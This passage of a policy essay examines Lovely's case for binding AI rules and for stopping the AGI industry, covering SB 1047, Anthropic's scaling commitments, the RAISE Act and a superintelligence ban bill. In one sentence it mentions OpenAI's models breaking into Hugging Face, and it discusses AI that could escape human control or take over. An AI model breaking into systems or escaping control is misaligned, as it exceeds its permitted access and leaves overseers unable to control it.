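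Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* later examined where the idea of a race came from. It describes a 2021 national commission, chaired by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and full of industry insiders, that warned about China and called for the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI. The insiders had an obvious interest in that advice, but they may also have believed it, which makes it harder to show that they acted "cynically" than that they acted "conveniently". A Lawfare article argues that the comparison with the space race fails because AI has no finish line. Lovely can't rely too heavily on this argument, because he considers an intelligence explosion possible, and one might give the first country to reach it a lead that nobody could overcome.

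### Why solving alignment would not be enough

Lovely says that solving alignment is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for dealing with the dangers of the Obsoleting Project. It would not be sufficient because, even if researchers found a way to make any AI system obey, employers could still use AI to replace their workers, and a dictator could still order it to fire on a crowd. If the method were slow or expensive, some companies would probably skip it.

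The first half is more surprising, because safety researchers generally treat alignment as the problem that must be solved. Lovely seems to reason that a machine doesn't need to be aligned if nobody builds it, and in Obsolete he says that stopping is the only answer that adequately avoids the dangers. But if even one developer goes on to build a superintelligence, technical alignment becomes urgently necessary again.

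### How Anthropic's promises fared

In February 2024 a senior safety researcher at a leading AI company told Lovely that voluntary self-governance works for a time, but that competitive pressure overrides it once AI gets close to human level. In May 2025 Lovely argued that Anthropic, the company with the strongest reputation for safety, was already retreating from its safety commitments. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic ranked models by danger and promised to define the fourth safety level by the time a model reached the third. It then released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections, without having done everything it had promised for the fourth.

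Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was out of date, and that its current policy did set capability thresholds for the fourth level. Lovely answered that the original had also promised tests for early warning signs, which were missing. The company denied that it could change the policy whenever it liked, saying that changes needed approval from its board, in consultation with a trust meant to be independent. But no public authority had a say in those changes. When a reader pointed out that Anthropic had also just weakened its security requirements, Lovely agreed that this was the more significant retreat. He disclosed receiving funding from the Omidyar Network, an investor in Anthropic.

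In February 2026 Anthropic gave up the central promise. Futurism reported that the company would no longer commit to stop training a model, or to withhold it, if it couldn't guarantee adequate safeguards. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The researcher had told Lovely something very similar two years earlier.

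Kaplan also said that stopping wouldn't help anyone. This defense is better than it may appear, because if rivals release equally dangerous models anyway, one firm's delay might barely reduce the chance of disaster. Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop commitments that its rivals didn't share. But a promise to stop that lapses when rivals speed up offers no protection in a race, and Kaplan's reasoning is a good argument for a rule that binds every company.

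The change also tests the claim that reputation keeps companies honest. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a company suffers for going back on its promises even when it has strong reasons to do so. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf said Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used for marketing. Any damage Anthropic expected to its reputation was not enough to make it keep the promise.

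## From binding rules to stopping the AGI industry

Long before Anthropic dropped its promise, Lovely wanted rules that would bind every company. In 2024 he backed SB 1047, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener. Two years later he was calling for an end to the whole effort to build AGI.

### California's SB 1047

The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and Brice (2024) reported in *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* that their developers would have had to run safety tests. Lovely wrote in Jacobin's *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) that the state could have made a developer pay damages and further penalties if its model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage and its safeguards fell short of industry best practices or government standards. Employees who reported dangers would have had legal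 protection.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who opposed the bill, noted in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?* that it would also have made data centers check who their customers were, set up a regulator and an industry of safety auditors, and started a public computing service. He called it sweeping, although its supporters often called it "light touch", and complained that only the liability provision got much public debate.

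Liability was the part Lovely cared about most. He told Current Affairs that the law doesn't need to spell out precautions, because industry and government bodies can work out best practices and companies that ignore them can pay for the damage. This flexibility offers an answer to skeptics who say that nobody knows how to regulate a technology this new. But a company that fully followed poor industry practice might cause a catastrophe and owe nothing. Much would have depended on how demanding the government's standards were.

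Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He warned that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED reported. His concern was reasonable, since smaller models can be dangerous too, and a fixed threshold will miss more of them as training gets cheaper. That is a reason for a broader law, but the veto left even the largest models without these rules.

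Lovely looked for the explanation in money and influence. In an October op-ed for The Guardian, he noted that about two thirds of each chamber had voted for the bill. Sympathetic groups had funded or run most of the polls in its favor, but 62 percent of Californians still supported it in a poll that tested an opponent's arguments against it. Google, Meta and OpenAI resisted the bill, and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz hired lobbyists close to Newsom. Eight California Democrats in Congress asked for a veto. The first three to sign had together taken more than $4 million in political contributions from the industry. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, then publicly opposed the bill. Her husband held between $16 million and $80 million in stocks and options in four large technology companies, though her spokesperson told Lovely that she owned no stocks and was not involved in the trades.

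None of this shows why Newsom did not sign the bill. The contributions went to members of Congress, and those who represent Silicon Valley would probably receive its money however they voted on AI. Lovely gave Current Affairs a simpler explanation: Newsom might have signed if he had thought a catastrophe was reasonably likely to happen before he ran for president. Lovely also recognized that politicians are slow to believe such warnings because a precaution that prevents a disaster looks unnecessary afterward. He expected strong rules to follow some smaller disaster, and worried that they would be a hasty fix.

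### Whistleblowers and the RAISE Act

The New York Times published Lovely's *Laws Need to Catch Up to Artificial Intelligence's Unique Risks* on the day of the veto. Lovely (2024) asked for much less than SB 1047 because he didn't expect a comprehensive federal law soon. He proposed that Congress protect AI employees who reported to it what they reasonably believed was a significant safety risk from a model, and that it appoint a special inspector general to hear from them. Companies would have to tell their staff about this channel.

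Existing law mostly protects people who report illegal conduct, but a company can build something very dangerous without breaking any law. Lovely modeled his proposal on nuclear energy, where people who report violations are better protected than most whistleblowers. He had good evidence that silence was a problem in AI. For about five years OpenAI had used nondisclosure agreements to keep departing employees from criticizing it, and when it dropped them, a wave of criticism followed. His proposal would have helped Congress find out about a dangerous model but wouldn't have given anyone the power to stop its release.

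New York's legislature tried to supply that power in its version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. According to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, that version barred a company from releasing a model if the company's own tests found an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before she signed the bill on 19 December 2025. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) noted that only a week earlier, President Trump had signed an order aimed at overriding state AI laws.

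The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) describes a law that requires the largest developers to have basic safety and security protocols for severe risks. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that the law closely follows SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025. Both laws require developers to publish their plans for handling severe risks and report safety incidents to the state. These binding duties make it easier to catch a company that breaks its commitments, but companies write their own plans and can still write weak ones.

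Lovely has no known public position on the RAISE Act. Alex Bores, the assemblyman who wrote it, calls Lovely's book *Obsolete* "a masterpiece" on the book's website.

### From a pause button to a stop

In April 2026 Lovely told readers of Obsolete that he had been asking for too little. While writing the book, he had looked for proposals that would improve humanity's chances without getting him "written off as naive", such as building a pause button so that governments could halt AI development later if necessary. He decided that he hadn't been serious himself in trying to impress "Very Serious People". He wrote that only stopping would adequately avoid the dangers, and that the people in charge wouldn't stop unless enough people demanded it.

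He wrote this about three months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so the break-in can't explain his change of mind. He didn't cite new evidence of danger. He had become more hopeful about politics, partly because public concern about AI had grown so quickly and partly because of what he had read about the 1980s campaign against nuclear weapons. The defeat of SB 1047 may also have contributed to the change. Majorities in the polls and in the legislature supported the bill, but one governor could veto it with few political consequences.

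The two proposals are closer than he makes them sound. To stop the industry, a government would need the legal power to order it, a way to find the data centers, and penalties for companies that carried on. A pause button would consist of the same things, so the disagreement is over when to press it. If governments wait, the people deciding will have to give up much more valuable models, and by Lovely's own argument about unplugging, that will be harder than it would be today. This is a good reason to stop early, but only for someone already convinced that the danger is coming.

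### What he would stop, and what he would build

Lovely told McKenzie that the AGI industry should stop because it is dangerous and democratically illegitimate. To resume, it would have to win the public's approval and show that its labor-replacing machine was safe enough to build. He doesn't want to stop all AI, and said that "the type of AI matters a lot". Meanwhile he wants more tools like AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. He doubts that many people who say they hate AI would object to AlphaFold, and said he had heard even a host of the left-wing podcast Chapo Trap House praise the use of AI in science.

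This reverses the burden of proof. Under SB 1047 a company could have released a model and answered for a catastrophe afterwards. Lovely would now make it get permission first, just as drug companies in the United States must show that a medicine is safe and effective before they sell it. But nobody has a test comparable to a drug trial for a machine that may be more capable than the people testing it. Since Lovely doubts that alignment has a purely technical solution, his conditional stop might become permanent, at least for superintelligence.

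Lovely's demand for consent is easier to defend than it may seem, because the popularity of chatbots doesn't show that the public has already consented. Chatbots are among the fastest-growing consumer products ever, and Lovely accepts that people find them useful, as he does himself. But using a chatbot to write a letter doesn't mean agreeing that its successors should take over one's job. He also pointed out that people can't always refuse AI even now, because Google puts its Gemini model into the documents they work on. He has less evidence that the public would vote to stop the industry. The polls he analyzed for the Guardian op-ed found that Americans worry about AI, favor regulation and don't trust companies to police themselves, but a person can believe all of that and still want the industry to continue under strict rules.

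Lovely calls the whole program "AI reform." Reformers blame competition, concentrated power and a lack of accountability for both present and future harms, so he hopes the program can keep unlikely allies together. According to Jacobin's review of the book, AI has already put Elon Musk on the same side as the Service Employees International Union, against Nancy Pelosi and Marc Andreessen.

Lovely wants expert agencies to regulate the AI that remains. He takes his history of such agencies from Mark MacCarthy's book *Regulating Digital Industries*. For almost 150 years, he told McKenzie, American governments responded to a new industry by creating an agency of specialists to manage it, as they did with railroads, radio, television and drugs. Software came along in the 1970s, just as Jimmy Carter and then Ronald Reagan were deregulating, so it never got an agency, and neither did social media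 or AI. If he is right, light regulation of software was a historical accident rather than a considered judgment that software is different.

### Is AGI inevitable?

None of this would matter if AGI were inevitable. In a July 2025 Guardian essay, which he excerpted in Obsolete, Lovely argued that people make technology for many powerful reasons, and that they can change those reasons and have done so before. He was responding to Sam Altman's remark that "technology happens because it is possible" and to the effective accelerationists' claim that AGI follows from the second law of thermodynamics. *Keep the Future Human* calls inevitability "a choice masquerading as fate" and makes a similar case for building powerful tools without creating a successor species.

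That answers the claim that AGI is fated, but an argument heard inside the AI labs is harder to answer. It holds that if one company doesn't build AGI, a less responsible one will. A company can believe this without believing in fate, and it may well be right about its own case. The argument doesn't show that the companies couldn't all stop together, but it does mean that a stop has to cover nearly everyone, including companies in other countries. This is why Lovely's choice of precedent matters so much.

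### The Nuclear Freeze

The Nuclear Freeze was an American campaign of the early 1980s that called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. President Reagan opposed it and was building up the American arsenal, but in 1987 he signed a treaty with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev that abolished a whole class of missiles. Lovely credits the movement with getting Reagan to "about-face on arms control", and says researching it helped convince him that stopping AI is "ambitious, but eminently achievable".

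He had been more doubtful in late 2024, when he told Current Affairs that an agreement between the United States and China was "utopian in some sense". His interviewer, Nathan J. Robinson, objected that the superpowers had managed to control arms at the height of the Cold War, and that even Reagan had come to see the need. Lovely replied that by the end of the Cold War people widely believed that nobody could win a nuclear war. Many people think somebody could win with AI. American hawks fear that China will use superintelligence to take over the world, and China has reason to fear the same of the United States. A government that worries only about such misuse should want to build superintelligence first. It has a reason to stop only if it also believes that it might lose control of it, in which case nobody would win.

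This was a good answer to Robinson, and still is a good objection to Lovely's later view. Reagan's change of course is also weaker evidence than it looks. Gorbachev came to power in 1985 and badly wanted a deal, so it is hard to tell how much the movement contributed. The superpowers never adopted the freeze, and they kept thousands of warheads. The episode suggests that public pressure can help get a hostile president to negotiate, which is a smaller achievement than shutting down an industry.

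Verification would be easier than it is for missiles in some ways and harder in others. Satellites can see large data centers, just as they can count missile silos. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and the United States already tries to keep them from China, so governments could limit who trains the largest models. Software is much harder to control. Anyone who has a trained model can copy it, and nobody can recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. Better methods also reduce the number of chips needed for a given result, so a cap on computing, unlike a cap on missiles, would have to get tighter over time.

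Missiles also earned governments no revenue, and building fewer of them saved money. The Freeze campaigners had to overcome arms manufacturers and fear of the Soviets, but few voters or pension funds would have lost much if the campaign had succeeded. AI companies and their investors, by contrast, expect enormous profits, and Lovely concedes that the money going into the Obsoleting Project is the best reason to think it can't be stopped.

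Lovely's plan in 2024 was to begin with domestic rules, build up to an agreement between the United States and China, and only then attempt a wider one. That order still makes sense for stopping the AGI industry. *Keep the Future Human* argues that limits on AI would need less international cooperation than people suppose, but they would need at least the countries able to train the largest models to take part.

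### Can government be trusted with it?

McKenzie doubts that Washington could regulate AI well even if it wanted to. He said the people who regulated railroads could explain how a locomotive worked, but many critics of AI now refuse to learn about it or talk to the people who make it. Some are looking for "hammers" to hit the technology industry with. He says he is open to prudent regulation but has seen little sign that people are capable of it.

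Lovely replied that politicians have never been experts in everything they legislate on, so they call witnesses and commission reports. He said the politicians who regulated nuclear power didn't understand fission very well, yet nuclear power became very safe. He allowed that they might have overregulated it. McKenzie thinks they did much worse than that. He repeated a joke that if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's purpose had been to freeze the industry, it would hardly have had to change its daily work for forty years. He also said that abandoning nuclear energy after a few accidents had been very bad for humanity.

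The nuclear case supports Lovely in suggesting that a government without much scientific knowledge can hold back a powerful industry. But it is more troubling for the other half of his program, because a regulator clumsy enough to stall a useful source of energy could also stall the scientific tools he wants more of.

He also told McKenzie that an industry has no automatic right to exist, and named tobacco and fossil fuels as products whose harms are inherent. McKenzie was willing to debate a ban on tobacco, because it can't be reformed into something else. AI isn't like that, and Lovely's enthusiasm for AlphaFold shows that he knows it. Tobacco and fossil fuels are also discouraging examples for anyone who hopes to stop an industry, since both are still sold worldwide decades after scientists established their harms.

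### What a stop would cost

Lovely responded less fully to McKenzie's other objections. McKenzie said that turning AI off might no longer be possible and would have its own costs, just as it would have been a mistake to abandon medicine because of thalidomide, the drug that caused severe birth defects. Lovely replied only "Yeah". Earlier, McKenzie had described people using chatbots to write formal letters that get banks to correct errors or insurers to pay for scans. Lovely gave the example of Matt Bruenig, a left-wing policy analyst who used Claude Code to build a searchable database of labor board records for people organizing their workplaces.

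These benefits come from general-purpose models made by the companies Lovely wants to stop. A specialized program like AlphaFold can't do tasks such as writing to a bank. His proposal could let people keep existing models and ban only the training of more capable ones, which would preserve most of these uses. But the headline on his September op-ed, "It's time to shut it down", suggests something more drastic. How much people would lose from a stop depends heavily on which he means.

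McKenzie also warned that AlphaFold and biological weapons are "the same picture". A tool that predicts what a protein will do can help design a harmful one, and a careless laboratory might make it to order. Lovely again said "Yeah", consistent with his telling Current Affairs in 2024 that AI was "the ultimate dual-use technology". His distinction survives the objection, because a program that predicts protein shapes isn't going to escape human control or take everyone's job. But stopping the AGI industry would not remove the danger of misuse, and someone would still have to check who uses these tools and what the laboratories make.

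An essay for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, written before the book came out, casts Lovely and Dario Amodei as opposing kinds of prophet. It argues that this "binary" of machines and humans is misleading because people are still deciding what AI will be used for. Lovely agrees that people decide, and he complained to McKenzie that the public sees only two levers, "go fast" and "stop". The criticism is unfair to his program as a whole, which would expand some kinds of AI. It is fairer to how he presents the program, because he writes that there is "really only one answer", which is to stop, and readers could easily miss the part about AlphaFold.

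Christopher Webb, who reviewed the book for Jacobin, is much friendlier and thinks Lovely mostly succeeds in dismantling the rival camps' arguments. But he notes that Lovely looks at obsolescence from above, as a problem of political economy, while other recent books begin with workers. This could be a weakness in a plan that depends on mass support, since many of the people the movement needs will come to it because of what is happening at their own jobs.

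### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026, the month the book was published, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill close to Lovely's position. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it, and Lovely is not known to have endorsed it.

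The department resembles the expert agency Lovely wants, and the pause resembles his proposed stop to the AGI industry. The main difference is the target. Lovely objects to any machine that can replace human labor, and a ban on superintelligence alone would allow one that was no smarter than people. For him, a lot therefore depends on the pause and the list of precursors. That list is hard to draft. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected in November that the bill would criminalize AI that already exists, while a narrower list might let companies get very close to superintelligence. Anyone who tried to write Lovely's own proposal into law would face the same problem.

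Casar has since prioritized a smaller measure, a ban on AI that builds better AI. The ban would target the intelligence explosion but still allow companies to replace their workers with AI.
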